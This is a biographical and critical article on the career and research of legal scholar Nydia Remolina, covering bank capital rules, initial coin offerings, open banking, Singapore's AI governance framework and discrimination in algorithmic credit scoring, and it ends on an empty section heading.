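# Nydia Remolina: career and research in financial regulation and AI governance

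## Legal training and practice in Colombia and New York, 2004–2018

Nydia Remolina (also Nydia Remolina León) is a Colombian-trained lawyer and Assistant Professor of Law at Singapore Management University (SMU), where she works on financial regulation and the governance of artificial intelligence. She came to those subjects through banking.

Fintech, short for financial technology, means financial services built on new technology, such as app-based lending, digital payments and crypto-assets. It is difficult for lawyers because much financial law applies to particular kinds of institution, like banks and brokers, and a fintech firm may do some of a bank's work without being a bank.

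Capital requirements set a minimum for how much of a bank's lending must be funded by its shareholders rather than by money it owes to others, chiefly depositors. If a bank has lent 100 and 8 of that came from shareholders, borrowers can default on 8 before anyone else loses money. The international standards come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded in 1974. *The Dark Side of Implementing Basel Capital Requirements* (Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina, 2019) traces how the standards grew. The 1988 accord set the minimum at 8 percent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk, so a loan in the 100 percent class needs 8 of capital for every 100 lent and a loan in the 50 percent class needs 4. After the 2008 crisis, Basel III raised the minimum for common equity, the capital that absorbs losses most reliably, from 2 to 4.5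 percent of risk-weighted assets and added a further buffer of 2.5 percent.

Remolina began her career at Colombia's self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces conduct rules for firms in the market but is not part of the state. OECD's *Colombia financial markets 2016* (2016) lists it separately from the Superintendence of Finance, the state supervisor, which takes its powers from statute.

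### Bogotá: the self-regulator, the bank and the early papers

Remolina studied law at Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Bogotá and was on the honour roll from 2004 to 2009. In 2007, a law and economics review published her article on acquittals for manslaughter in cases where the victim's own negligence caused the accident. She received her law degree in July 2010 and a specialist degree in capital markets, in which she ranked first of 19, in July 2011, according to an earlier CV on the Singapore Management University website.

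Remolina's January 2026 CV from Singapore Management University lists work in legal and enforcement affairs at the securities market's self-regulatory organisation in 2008 and 2009, before she had her degree. She spent part of 2010 as an associate at the law firm DLA Piper and joined the bank group Bancolombia the same year as senior lawyer for treasury, trading and derivatives. A bank's treasury manages its funding and its positions in currencies and interest rates, so its legal work concerns contracts with other financial firms more than loans to customers. She was Bancolombia's manager of regulation and policy affairs from 2011 to 2015.

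The dated entries in her CV show four years as a manager there and about nine years with the group in total, over two periods, but the summary at the top describes her as a manager there for more than ten years. The European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) is more careful, giving her around ten years in the financial industry and law firms combined.

Her 2010 article analyses Article 74 of Act 1328, a 2009 Colombian statute, and the effect of close-out netting when a party to over-the-counter derivatives becomes insolvent. Over-the-counter derivatives are privately negotiated contracts between two parties whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate. Two banks may have hundreds of these contracts with each other, with each bank owing money on some of them. Under close-out netting, when one side fails, all the contracts end at once and are replaced by a single net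 sum.

Suppose a company goes bankrupt owing a bank 100 on one contract, while the bank owes the company 80 on another, and ordinary creditors recover 30 percent of what they are owed. Without netting, the bank must pay its 80 in full but recovers only 30 of its 100, leaving it 50 out of pocket. With netting, it has a single claim for the difference of 20 and collects 6. Netting therefore leaves the bank 56 better off, with money that would otherwise have gone to the company's other creditors. This makes netting a policy question as well as a drafting one, because it stops one failure from bringing down the firms on the other side of the contracts at the expense of those other creditors.

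The 2011 paper examined the securities market from the perspective of small and medium-sized companies. It assessed an "alternative investment market", which typically admits smaller companies under less strict requirements than a main exchange, and proposed ways to deepen it. The Colombian Stock Exchange awarded the paper first place in the postgraduate category of a national contest and published it in its journal. In 2014, while managing regulatory affairs at Bancolombia, Remolina contributed a study of the costs of financial regulation in Colombia to a volume from the country's National Association of Financial Institutions. She went on to study what regulation costs and who pays for it in her graduate work.

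### Stanford, and the price of a Colombian loan

Remolina went to Stanford in 2015 with scholarships from Colfuturo, a Colombian foundation, and from the Stanford Program in International Legal Studies. She received her Master of the Science of Law in 2016. Her paper on the failure of the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox won a best-paper prize in a course on the future of law and finance.

In her thesis, though, she still wrote about banks, examining whether the Basel III capital requirements made loans in Colombia more expensive. Her adviser was Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Colombia was a good place to study this. It did not belong to the Basel Committee, and its banks had come through 2008 without major trouble because they held no securities built on American subprime mortgages. It still started to adopt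 Basel III in 2012, when the government also wanted to bring more people into the financial system.

According to Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina's summary, the thesis found that higher core equity requirements made loans more expensive. Unlike earlier studies of emerging economies, it found no robust effect on the quantity of lending. The summary doesn't give the size of the price increase, so it is hard to judge whether a borrower would have noticed.

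The two authors conclude from this that Basel rules reduced people's access to finance in Colombia, which goes further than the finding. More expensive credit presumably shuts some borrowers out. But if it had shut out many, one would expect lending to fall, and the thesis did not detect a fall, though there may have been one. The thesis was also finished in 2016, so it could test at most the early part of the reform. According to IFLR's *Colombia*, a briefing in a financial law magazine, later decrees required the country's banks to meet a new set of capital rules only from January 2021.

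### The argument against one-size-fits-all capital rules

Remolina's co-author, Aurelio Gurrea-Martínez, was then a teaching fellow at Harvard Law School and executive director of the Ibero-American Institute for Law and Finance, where she was a research associate. They finished a first draft of the article in July 2017 and summarised it the next month in *Implementing Basel Capital Requirements* (2017), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The *Journal of International Economic Law* published the final version in 2019 and later included it in a collection of its highly cited work.

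They do not dispute that capital makes banks safer, but their argument starts from what it costs a bank to obtain. Interest on debt is tax-deductible and payments to shareholders generally are not, so at a tax rate of 30 percent, a bank saves 1.5 in tax by paying 5 in interest rather than in dividends. Deposits are cheaper still, close to free. Issuing shares can require shareholder votes, notaries and registries, and a bank in a country with a shallow capital market may have to list abroad and hire two sets of lawyers. When a regulator demands more equity, the bank can lend less, which shrinks the risky assets that the requirement applies to, or it can lend as before and charge more. Both responses hurt borrowers, especially where many people already have no bank credit and the alternative is a loan shark.

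For richer countries, Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina rely on other researchers' estimates. Shekhar Aiyar and colleagues, using British data from 1998 to 2007, found that one extra percentage point of required capital cut credit growth by 6.5 to 7.2 percent. In France, Matthieu Brun and colleagues found that when the move to Basel II loosened capital requirements, a 2 percent reduction was associated with a 1.5 percent rise in corporate lending. The evidence for emerging markets is more limited, consisting of Remolina's own thesis and a Chinese study by Li Ma and colleagues, who found that small businesses suffered most, apparently because they borrow from small banks, which new rules burden more.

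Basel standards are formally recommendations, and the Basel Committee has members from only 28 jurisdictions. Yet by 2018 around 70 others had issued final rules on the main Basel III definitions of capital. To explain why a country would adopt rules that hurt it, the two authors point to pressure from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which accompanied their assessments and loans. They also point to investors and rating agencies, who may see any departure from Basel as a sign of risk. A government could explain its reasons for departing, but reading the explanation would take longer than relying on a standard. Some pressure also came from banks. In Colombia, the industry encouraged regulators to recognise hybrid bonds as capital, although the local market had no such bonds and a bank wanting to issue the riskiest type would have had to go somewhere like the United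 States.

They mainly propose changing the tax system. They would end the tax advantage of debt for banks and let companies deduct a notional interest charge on equity, as Belgium did in a 2006 reform, so that banks would choose to hold more capital without being required to. They argue that this would not make credit more expensive too, because equity would become cheaper and governments would at the same time soften or even abandon the Basel requirements. The plan would therefore replace capital rules at least partly, and its success depends largely on whether a tax incentive could lead banks to hold as much capital as a legal minimum would.

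The other proposals concern who writes the standards and who judges compliance. Countries outside the Committee would get a real say through its regional groups. The 2017 version, for CLS Blue Sky Blog, also proposed an "apply or explain" system, in which a country that gave good reasons for departing from a rule would still count as compliant. The 2019 article proposes a milder form of this, in which countries could state their own case inside official international assessments.

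The case for higher capital distinguishes what equity costs a bank from what it costs society, and Anat Admati, Martin Hellwig and their co-authors argue that the cost to society is small. When a bank gives up the tax deduction for interest, for example, the treasury gains what the bank loses, so the country as a whole loses nothing. Equity should also get cheaper as a bank holds more of it, because a better-capitalised bank is a safer investment and its shareholders can accept a lower return. *Leverage, Risk and Regulatory Capital in Latin American Banks* sets out that mechanism and tests it on 14 years of data from the region. The benefit to weigh against these modest costs is fewer crises. David Miles and colleagues, writing for the Bank of England, put the best level of capital at perhaps double the Basel II ratio.

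Gurrea-Martínez and Remolina cite this literature and grant that it is unclear whether debt is cheaper than equity for society. They show only that equity is more expensive for the bank. Their article is weakest on the open question of whether, in a country like Colombia, the credit that borrowers lose outweighs the damage from the crises that more capital would prevent. They suggest that stability is a less pressing concern in many emerging economies because the banks are small and simple and a failure would have little effect abroad. This argument does little to address the risk to the country's own depositors and taxpayers, and they themselves mention that Colombia had a major financial crisis in the 1990s.

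Other research on Colombia has mixed results. Caicedo, Estrada and Laverde (2012), in *Countercyclical Banking Capital Buffers in a DSGE Model*, a working paper from the Colombian central bank, simulated the economy with and without Basel III and found that the extra capital improved stability without restricting banking activity. *Financial Stability and Credit in the Colombian Economy* uses actual data for 2010 to 2023 and finds that more regulatory capital slowed loan growth, though with economy-wide time series it is hard to tell whether banks are unwilling to lend or customers don't want to borrow. Loan-level data are better for that. Anguren, Jiménez and Peydró (2024) used such data in *Bank capital requirements and risk-taking*, a study of the European Union, and found that tighter Basel III requirements reduced the supply of credit to firms. On balance, the claim that capital requirements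 have some downside for borrowers has held up fairly well since 2019, but these findings don't establish whether that downside is too great.

Remolina worked at Bancolombia when both versions appeared, and both state the affiliation. A bank stands to gain from lighter capital rules, though that does not make the reasoning wrong.

### New York, the OECD and initial coin offerings

After Stanford, she spent 2016 and 2017 as a foreign associate in the New York office of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In 2017 she was also a senior adviser to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on financial regulation policy. By August 2017 she had returned to Bancolombia as legal adviser for digital transformation, innovation and policy affairs, a post she held from 2017 to 2021 according to her Singapore Management University faculty profile. While in that post, she also lectured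 at Javeriana and at the University of Los Andes.

Her writing also turned to financial technology. In 2017 she published a blog post on Delaware's plan to bring blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind bitcoin, into its company law, and she spoke at the IMF about regulatory initiatives on fintech. She then turned to initial coin offerings, in which a venture sells newly created digital tokens to the public, often for an established cryptocurrency, and spends the proceeds on building the promised project. The buyer may get access to a future service, something close to a share, or very little. This makes it hard for securities regulators to decide whether a token is a security. The decision matters because a seller of securities generally owes investors formal disclosure, while a seller of other tokens may owe them almost nothing.

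Remolina and Gurrea-Martínez released a working paper, *The Law and Finance of Initial Coin Offerings*, on 21 May 2018, according to her profile at the SMU Centre for AI & Data Governance, which she joined in 2019. Harvard Law School's corporate governance forum published a version that June, and Oxford University Press published the paper as a book chapter in 2019. They wrote two more chapters on the subject, one on legal, accounting and financial issues in 2020 and one on corporate governance in 2021.

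In 2018 Remolina spoke at the SEC in Washington on improving the rules for coin offerings, and at Argentina's securities commission in Buenos Aires on coin offerings more generally. In Madrid she taught on a programme for securities regulators that Harvard Law School runs with the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global association of such agencies. She also addressed the association's committee on retail investors. Her topics there included cryptocurrencies, new types of licence and regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out a product under supervision before the full rules apply.

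## Research at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance, 2019–2021

In 2019 Remolina became a research associate at SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance, a new law school unit funded by the Singapore government. In June 2018 the government had announced three initiatives on AI ethics and governance. According to the Asia Society, these were an advisory council with members from government and business, a discussion paper from the country's data protection regulator, and an academic research programme. SMU took on the research. Remolina and Seah (2019), in *How to address the AI Governance discussion?*, date the programme to September 2018 and put its grant at S$4.5 million over five years. The money came from the National Research Foundation in the Prime Minister's Office and the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency for the digital and media industries.

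The Centre's task was to study the law, policy and ethics of AI and data use, support the advisory council, and inform debate in government and industry. Yeong Zee Kin, a senior official at the data protection regulator, described a more practical purpose in an interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, for its *KAS-Strathclyde Interview Series on AI, Global Governance and Ethics*. He expected the research to show how existing laws could deal with new problems, such as wrong decisions by autonomous systems.

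SMU School of Law's *Research Report 2019* lists Mark Findlay, a law professor also trained in criminology, as the Centre's director. The report records 16 working papers, 12 research articles and 28 seminars in 2019, the Centre's first full year. The Centre had separate research streams on AI and society, AI and business, and AI in specific industries, and Remolina worked on the financial industry. It later became the Centre for Digital Law, where her CV lists a fellowship starting in September 2025.

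Remolina remained a research associate until 2021 and also taught at the law school as adjunct faculty from 2020. According to her CV, she also kept her advisory post at Bancolombia until 2021. She was therefore advising a bank while writing about how governments should regulate banks, an overlap most relevant to her paper on open banking.

### A speech on Singapore's AI strategy

Remolina wrote the 2019 paper on AI strategy with Josephine Seah, another research associate. It is the text of a speech that Goh Yihan, the dean of the law school, gave in Tokyo that July at a conference on AI and robot law. Its main subject is the Model AI Governance Framework, which Singapore had launched at Davos in January as a voluntary guide for companies.

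Under the framework, a company decides how closely a person should be involved by considering how much harm a wrong decision by its AI system could do. In matters of life and death, a person should always make the final decision. The company should also make particular people responsible for the system, record where its data came from, and be able to explain to customers how the system reaches its decisions.

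Remolina and Seah defend Singapore's decision not to make its AI framework compulsory. They consider AI too new for firm rules and expect regulators to learn from companies that try the framework and report back. Companies have a reason to take part because following the framework helps them show that they handle personal data responsibly. Remolina and Seah also compared Singapore's approach with those of other governments and found broad agreement that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair. None of the national frameworks was binding at the time, but the two expected that to change as the long-term effects of AI became clearer.

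The speech's one worked example is a system from the company UCARE.AI that estimates hospital bills before patients are admitted. Four major hospitals in Singapore used it, and its estimates were four times as accurate as those of the previous method. The company kept checking the predictions against real results and met the hospitals' experts every week. The speech also claims that automation would effectively remove discrimination by income or insurance coverage, but a system trained on old bills would learn to predict higher bills for insured patients if hospitals had charged them more in the past. Elsewhere, the speech warns that facial recognition can discriminate because of the data used to train it.

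They argue more convincingly about the problems a framework cannot fix. Hackers had recently stolen the personal details of 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of healthcare institutions, along with the prime minister's prescriptions. The hackers were highly skilled, but an inquiry also found security weaknesses that the organisation could have fixed beforehand and staff who lacked the training to respond. In another case, a trial put sensors on the doors of elderly people's homes to monitor their activity. Residents disliked being treated as vulnerable, and some covered the sensors with towels.

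The speech does more to explain and promote government policy than to test it. One company's experience cannot show whether the framework changes how businesses behave, and the Centre depended on government funding. Remolina and Goh wrote about the framework again in 2020, for a Shanghai research institute's collection of views from 50 experts.

### How open banking works

Open banking lets customers share their bank data, including their income, spending and debts, with another firm, for example to see all their accounts in one app. Remolina (2020), in *Open banking*, explains how the data move and compares how governments regulate this. The Centre first issued the working paper in October 2019, and the university's repository dates its copy to May 2020.

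The data travel through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software make requests to another's. The customer first authorises the app to see the account. The app then sends a request to the bank's API, identifying itself as an outside firm rather than the customer. If the firm has the necessary registration and the customer has agreed, the API returns the data. With a further permission, the app can also instruct the bank to make a payment from the account.

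An older method is screen scraping, in which the app typically logs in with the customer's own password and copies what it finds. This gives customers little control over what the app sees and makes it unclear who is liable for a data breach or fraud. With an API, the bank can limit what each firm may request and how often. The owner of an open API may still charge for its use.

Remolina expected a bigger change once banks opened up their services as well as their data. In banking-as-a-service, a company without a banking licence offers accounts or cards under its own brand while a licensed bank runs them. A budgeting app could then hold its users' money without becoming a bank. Banks would still be necessary, because someone has to take deposits and bear the risk of lending them out, but customers might no longer notice which bank they were using.

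### Who gains from open banking

Many governments promoted open banking to increase competition. In Britain, the competition authority found in 2016 that smaller and newer banks struggled to compete with established ones, and ordered the nine largest banks to share data when customers asked. Remolina argues that open banking could instead leave the market with fewer important firms. The largest technology companies already have tens of millions of customers, cheap capital and trusted brands, and open banking would give them the banks' data too. They could also use profits from their other businesses to undercut banks on price. Customers might then get most of their financial services through a few platforms.

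She had some grounds for this. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, had warned that the entry of large technology companies might not make markets more competitive in the longer term. In China, a fund run by Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, had become the world's largest money market fund by 2017. There was also a danger to financial stability, because banks build up capital partly by retaining profits, and those that lose business to technology companies may have less capital to absorb losses.

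Sharing data also gives criminals more places to steal it from. Financial regulators write the cybersecurity rules for banks, but the company running a platform may not be a financial firm. Data protection law doesn't necessarily fill the gap. The European Union's privacy regulation and its open banking rules both took effect in 2018, but officials had worked on them separately, and they were hard to reconcile in practice.

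Remolina compares three regulatory models:

- **Compulsory sharing.** The European Union required banks to give registered firms access to payment accounts with the customer's permission. Britain added a standard format for the APIs. Australia planned a general right for customers to share their data, beginning with banking and extending to energy and telecommunications.
- **Market development.** Singapore published technical guidance and a register of APIs but did not require banks to open any. The Singaporean bank DBS still launched a platform with 155 of them in 2017. Japan also relied on encouragement, with a target of 80 banks by 2020.
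- **Sandboxes.** Some countries made open banking part of their regulatory sandboxes. Singapore did this as well, and in 2018 it launched a cross-border sandbox and marketplace where banks and fintech firms could connect through APIs.

Remolina concludes that countries should not all adopt the same open banking rules, as she and Gurrea-Martínez had concluded about bank capital rules. She advises against making data sharing compulsory where the fintech market is still undeveloped. Her main example is Mexico, whose fintech law required all financial service providers, not only banks, to share data. She found no major open banking developments there. A pilot had produced 12 APIs, eight for branch and cash machine locations and four for product information.

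It was too early to conclude much from this. In *Open Banking Colombia*, Lega (2022), the director of Colombia's Financial Regulation Unit, dates the implementation of Mexico's scheme to 2020, after Remolina's paper first appeared. Her European evidence was also early. Only 59 percent of 442 banks had met a March 2019 deadline for letting outside firms test their systems, but in Britain 40 banks besides the nine ordered to do so were already using the common standards. She points out that there was no empirical evidence that compulsory sharing increased competition, but there was also little evidence for her own forecast of concentration.

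Two of her recommendations would help established banks directly. She wants data sharing to be reciprocal, so that a technology company receiving a bank's data would have to share its own when customers ask. Otherwise an online retailer could combine a customer's bank records with their shopping history while the bank had only its own records. She also thinks regulators should let banks charge for data. Reciprocity seems a reasonable answer to the danger from large technology companies, though it could burden a small start-up that has to build the same systems. Charging is harder to reconcile with the aim of competition, because a bank could set a price that keeps rivals out. Mexico's law tried to prevent this by allowing charges only if they did not become a barrier to new firms. The paper gives Remolina's affiliation only as SMU and does not disclose her post at Bancolombia, which had an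 interest in both questions.

Parts of the paper are unfinished. The chapter on whether risk-based supervision is enough is mostly advice to banks about software and working with developers, and a list of ways to earn money from APIs is missing, with the words "insert table" in its place. Her recommendation that financial, competition and data protection authorities work together is better supported, because the trouble with Europe's two sets of rules illustrates the problems that a lack of coordination causes.

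Soon afterwards, in October 2020, Colombia's Financial Regulation Unit added a study of open banking to its agenda for the end of the year, according to Directorio Legislativo's *URF Updates 2020 Regulatory Agenda Including Open Banking Study* (2020). By March 2022 the unit's director, Lega, was presenting a voluntary model. This was in line with Remolina's advice, but Singapore and Japan had already chosen voluntary systems, so the similarity is weak evidence of her influence. She developed her views further in a 2023 article on open finance.

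### Personal data in the pandemic

In 2020 Remolina also worked on personal data outside finance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments used phone apps to trace people who had been near someone infected. The apps' records can help contain an outbreak, but they can also reveal whom people meet, and a government might want to keep using them after the emergency.

Remolina, Findlay and two colleagues, Loke Jia Yuan and Benjamin Tham, released a paper on 4 May 2020 about surveillance and tracing, including the responsible use of data after the COVID-19 crisis. She and Findlay released another on 22 May about regulating the use of personal data under COVID-19 controls, which became a book chapter in 2022. The Centre also began a project in 2020 with Munich Technology in Society and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. According to SMU Yong Pung How School of Law's *Shaping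 the Future of Law* (2020), the partners wanted a method for judging disputed control technologies against international rule-of-law standards.

Remolina returned to the subject of finance that July with a working paper on how the pandemic was affecting the move towards a data-driven financial system. The Asian Development Bank Institute published a version of it in a 2022 book.

### Digital self-determination

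In 2021 Findlay and Remolina wrote a theoretical paper on digital self-determination, the idea that people should be able to help decide how data about them are used. The Swiss foreign ministry supported the project with S$42,661 for the first half of that year.

The idea differs from treating data as property. An owner can sell a thing and give up any say over it, but people may still care years later what happens to the data a company holds about them. Ownership of data is also hard to assign because one record can be about several people, such as the tenant and the landlord when rent is paid by bank transfer.

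Digital self-determination also goes further than consent. Under consent, customers usually accept or refuse terms that a company has already written, though they may be able to withdraw later. Digital self-determination would require a bank or an app to give customers some say in those terms, including when it wants to use old data for a new purpose. The elderly residents who covered their door sensors had found a way to refuse, but a better arrangement would have let them help decide what the sensors recorded and who saw the results.

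The main difficulty is enforcement. A court can check whether a customer agreed to a contract, but it is much harder to decide whether they had enough influence over how a company uses data. Someone who urgently needs a loan also has little power to negotiate with the lender. The idea would probably need more specific legal duties, such as telling customers about a new use in advance and giving them a real chance to object.

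A second Swiss grant, of S$40,774, ran from October 2021 to May 2022 and paid for an "Open Finance and Digital Self-Determination Studio", which applied digital self-determination to financial data. Findlay and Remolina led the studio, with Wenxi Zhang as collaborator. Remolina chaired an open finance workshop that the Centre held under the studio's name in Singapore on 1 April 2022, and she presented the project at a conference in Switzerland that June.

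## Faculty appointment, teaching and research on credit scoring, from 2022

In January 2022 Remolina became Assistant Professor of Law at SMU's Yong Pung How School of Law. She was also the Centre's head of industry relations and led its work on fintech. Her SMU faculty profile dates the industry role from 2022 to 2025. Her January 2024 SMU CV gives 2019–2021, but its opening paragraph describes her as holding the post at the time, so the later dates are probably right.

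The open finance studio that Remolina led with Findlay held three workshops, which brought researchers together with bankers, fintech specialists, and financial and data regulators from Singapore and Switzerland. *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG's Studio for Digital Self-Determination* (Zhang, 2022) describes a debate about whether people should have the same rights over "opinion data" as over their personal data. Opinion data is what a company infers about a customer, such as how likely they are to repay a loan. Companies in Singapore did not have to disclose these inferences. Zhang attributes this to the EU's privacy regulation, though Singapore has its own data protection law.

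In September and November 2022, Remolina spoke at online sessions of the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a global association of financial firms. The November session was about credit scores based on new kinds of data. IIF's *Alternative Credit Scoring* (2022), a note on that session, praises data-sharing schemes in which banks can charge for their data and get data in return. Remolina had recommended both features in her open banking paper, but the note does not attribute views to individual speakers.

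### Teaching, and testimony in Ecuador

At SMU she teaches fintech law, financial and securities regulation, and a core course on comparative legal systems. Her master's-level courses cover fintech regulation and financial regulation in Singapore, Hong Kong and China. She has also taught single seminars on green finance and AI in finance, and professional courses on digital payments and cryptocurrencies.

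Before the appointment, she lectured on banking law and international financial regulation at Javeriana from 2012 to 2021 and on financial regulation at Los Andes from 2017 to 2021. She also taught fintech at the Centro de Estudios Garrigues in Madrid between 2016 and 2018. Since 2023 she has led a module on governance and supervision in a University of Cambridge course on open finance for financial regulators, according to her January 2026 CV from Singapore Management University.

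On 1 July 2022 she testified as an expert before Ecuador's National Assembly on strategies for regulating fintech. The Assembly had first debated a fintech bill on 10 May, according to Registro Oficial's *Ley Fintech* (2022), the law's text in the official gazette. It approved the bill that October with 74 votes, and the gazette published the law in December. Bloomberg Línea's *Ecuador’s Congress Approves Fintech Law* (2022) reports that the approved version barred banks from investing in fintech companies. Her CV gives only the title of her testimony, so it is unclear whether she supported that ban or influenced the bill.

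### How lenders make an algorithmic credit score

Remolina's main work of 2022, *The Role of Financial Regulators in the Governance of Algorithmic Credit Scoring*, argues that better algorithms and general AI guidelines will not make lending fair, and that financial regulators have to intervene. She had presented the research in Hong Kong in January 2021 and convened a webinar on it that June. The 25-page paper came out in the Centre's series in March 2022. Her January 2026 CV still lists it as a working paper submitted for publication.

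To make an algorithmic credit score, a lender starts with records of past loans, which show what it knew about each borrower when it made the loan and whether they repaid. A machine-learning program looks for combinations of details associated with repayment and uses them to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. The lender then compares this estimate with a cut-off. Suppose a lender earns 12 in interest on a loan of 100 and loses the full 100 if the borrower defaults. Ignoring other costs, it breaks even when about 89 percent of borrowers repay (100 out of 112), so it might accept only applicants with an estimate of at least 90 percent.

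Credit bureaus have used statistical models for decades. According to SMU City Perspectives' *Financial regulation in the age of AI* (2022), a university article about the paper, the big change came with data from smartphones, social media and location tracking. These alternative data let lenders score people who have never had a bank loan. Large technology companies can also score the small businesses that sell on their platforms.

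### Discrimination that a check of inputs misses

Some regulators try to prevent discrimination by barring lenders from asking about traits such as gender or race. Remolina tested this approach on 17,000 observations of loan applicants, which included traditional and alternative data. She found that it did not prevent unfair discrimination, because other variables reflected the missing trait. The World Bank gives credit limits as an example. Women's shorter formal financial histories and discrimination against them affected their limits, so a model that learns from those limits can repeat the pattern even without data on gender.

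SMU City Perspectives does not give the size of the gap she found, but a hypothetical example can show how such a gap arises. A lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and approves applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 90 percent. Its model considers only whether an applicant has a long credit history. In both groups, 95 percent of people with a long history repay. Among those with a short history, 60 percent would repay in A and 92 percent in B, where many reliable people have a short history only because banks used to turn them away.

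The model has no data on group membership, so it gives all 800 people with a short history the same estimate. In records from a time when the lender accepted everyone, 84 percent of such people repaid. This is below the cut-off, so the lender rejects them all.

| Illustrative figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Long history: lender approves | 800 | 400 |
| Short history: lender rejects | 200 | 600 |
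| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 120 | 552 |
| Share of all reliable borrowers whom the lender approves | 86% | 41% |

A regulator who checked only the inputs would find no protected trait and might approve the model. Checking the results would show that a reliable borrower in A is about twice as likely to get a loan as one in B. The lender also loses income, because it could have earned about 3 on each loan of 100 to B's applicants with short histories.

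But different approval rates do not prove that a model is unfair. If B's short-history applicants repaid only 60 percent of the time, as A's do, the lender would still approve 80 percent of A and 40 percent of B, but it would correctly expect to lose money on the people it rejected. A useful test therefore has to measure repayment as well as approval, and regulators have to decide which differences lenders must correct. According to SMU City Perspectives, the principle that AI should be fair is not specific enough in most jurisdictions to settle this.

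### Weak rights, missing data and unsupervised lenders

Remolina also argues that victims of discrimination often can't find out about it. Many countries let people see their credit report, but the report often doesn't explain how the lender or bureau reached the score. *A New Approach to Regulating Credit-Scoring AI*, The Regulatory Review's June 2022 summary of her paper, describes how companies protect their algorithms as trade secrets and how some machine-learning models are so complex that even their owners can't fully interpret them.

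Lenders also have little data on excluded groups. One missed payment damages a short credit record much more than a long one. The lack of data tends to persist, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Once the lender in the example stops accepting people with short histories, it gets no new evidence that many of them are reliable.

The financial regulator may have no authority over newer lenders. Remolina warns that these lenders can use their data to find vulnerable customers and charge them more. People with little access to banks are especially at risk, because a loan from an app may be easy to get but hard to repay.

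She compared the approaches of Kenya, the EU, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong, Singapore, the United States, Australia and Brazil, and concluded that none solved these problems. In her abstract, which Public Citizen reproduces in *Remolina paper on the role of financial regulators in the governance*, she presents her proposals as solutions for "any jurisdiction". This is surprising because she had argued against uniform rules for both bank capital and open banking. She is more cautious in SMU City Perspectives, where she asks for more empirical research on what each country needs.

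### Testing results and telling applicants about them

Remolina's main proposal is to require all lenders to test their models regularly for discriminatory results and correct any they find. In their 2019 paper on AI strategy, she and Seah had defended Singapore's choice of a voluntary framework. By 2022 she thought encouragement was not enough in lending, because companies found it hard to turn general principles into action. She did welcome Veritas, a project by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, to develop practical examples of fairness assessments for banks.

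A lender can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. If it isn't allowed to ask applicants about race, it has to guess from details such as names and addresses, and some guesses will be wrong. If it does ask, it holds sensitive data that someone could steal or misuse. The lender could keep the data away from the people and systems that decide on loans, or an independent body could hold it. Either arrangement would cost money and require applicants' trust, but without one of them her main remedy would be hard to carry out.

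She also wants applicants to have a right to know the score and other inferences that a lender used, so that they can check and challenge the decision. A lender could disclose these without revealing its whole algorithm, which makes trade secrecy a weaker objection. Complexity is a bigger problem, because the results of some models are difficult or impossible to explain to a consumer, according to the World Bank. Individual rights also can't replace testing, because even with a clear explanation, a rejected applicant from group B could learn that the reason was a short credit history but not that the lender was rejecting hundreds of reliable people from the same group.

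### Common duties, experimental loans and shared data

Remolina would apply the same duties to banks and other lenders. For example, all of them would have to tell borrowers what they report to credit bureaus. Equal duties would stop companies from avoiding consumer protection rules by lending without a banking licence, though participants in the studio's second workshop worried that tighter rules could limit the services firms offer. The change would also help banks compete with new rivals. Remolina herself worked at Bancolombia until 2021, the year she first presented the research.

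Her most unusual proposal is to use regulatory sandboxes to collect the missing repayment data. Under supervision, lenders would approve some people with relatively low scores and record whether they repaid. This would address the cause of the problem, because existing records can't fully show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Some of these loans will go bad. In the invented example, a lender would need about 700 loans to be reasonably sure that a group with a 92 percent repayment rate was above the 90 percent cut-off, and more than 50 of those borrowers would default. They could end up with debts they can't pay and a worse credit record than before. Zhang reports a related criticism from the workshop, that some schemes to widen access to finance still leave people without enough financial stability. A sandbox could reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, limiting debt collection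 and keeping defaults out of borrowers' credit records. The proposal seems reasonable with such protections, but without them the lender's research would harm vulnerable people.

She also proposes using open banking and open finance, under the financial regulator's control, to give lenders better data. A person who has never borrowed could show that they receive regular income and pay their rent on time. But this helps only people who already have an account, and according to Zhang, about 40 percent of people in the Asia-Pacific region have access to finance. Sharing data may also become less voluntary if lenders treat a refusal as a sign of risk. The IIF writes in its note that more data are not necessarily good data, and it expects traditional bureau scores to remain essential.

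### The EU's rules since 2022

When Remolina wrote, the European Commission had only proposed to classify AI credit scoring as high-risk. The EU kept that classification when it adopted the AI Act in 2024. Developers must examine their data for bias and ensure that a person can oversee the systems. Lenders must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of its role in the decision. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the latest.

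The Act partly addresses the problem of sensitive data by letting developers use data on traits such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. It also generally makes financial supervisors responsible for enforcing its rules on banks, as Remolina would want. But it does not expressly require lenders to compare their approval rates across groups.

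Other EU law has moved closer to her proposed right to know. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau itself makes an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on its score. In February 2025 the court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how such a decision used their data. A new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from November 2026, also bars lenders from using social network data to assess whether a consumer can repay. The EU has gone further on information and alternative data than on testing results. It has not adopted her idea of experimental loans to low-scoring applicants as a general policy.

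### Open finance and shared AI systems

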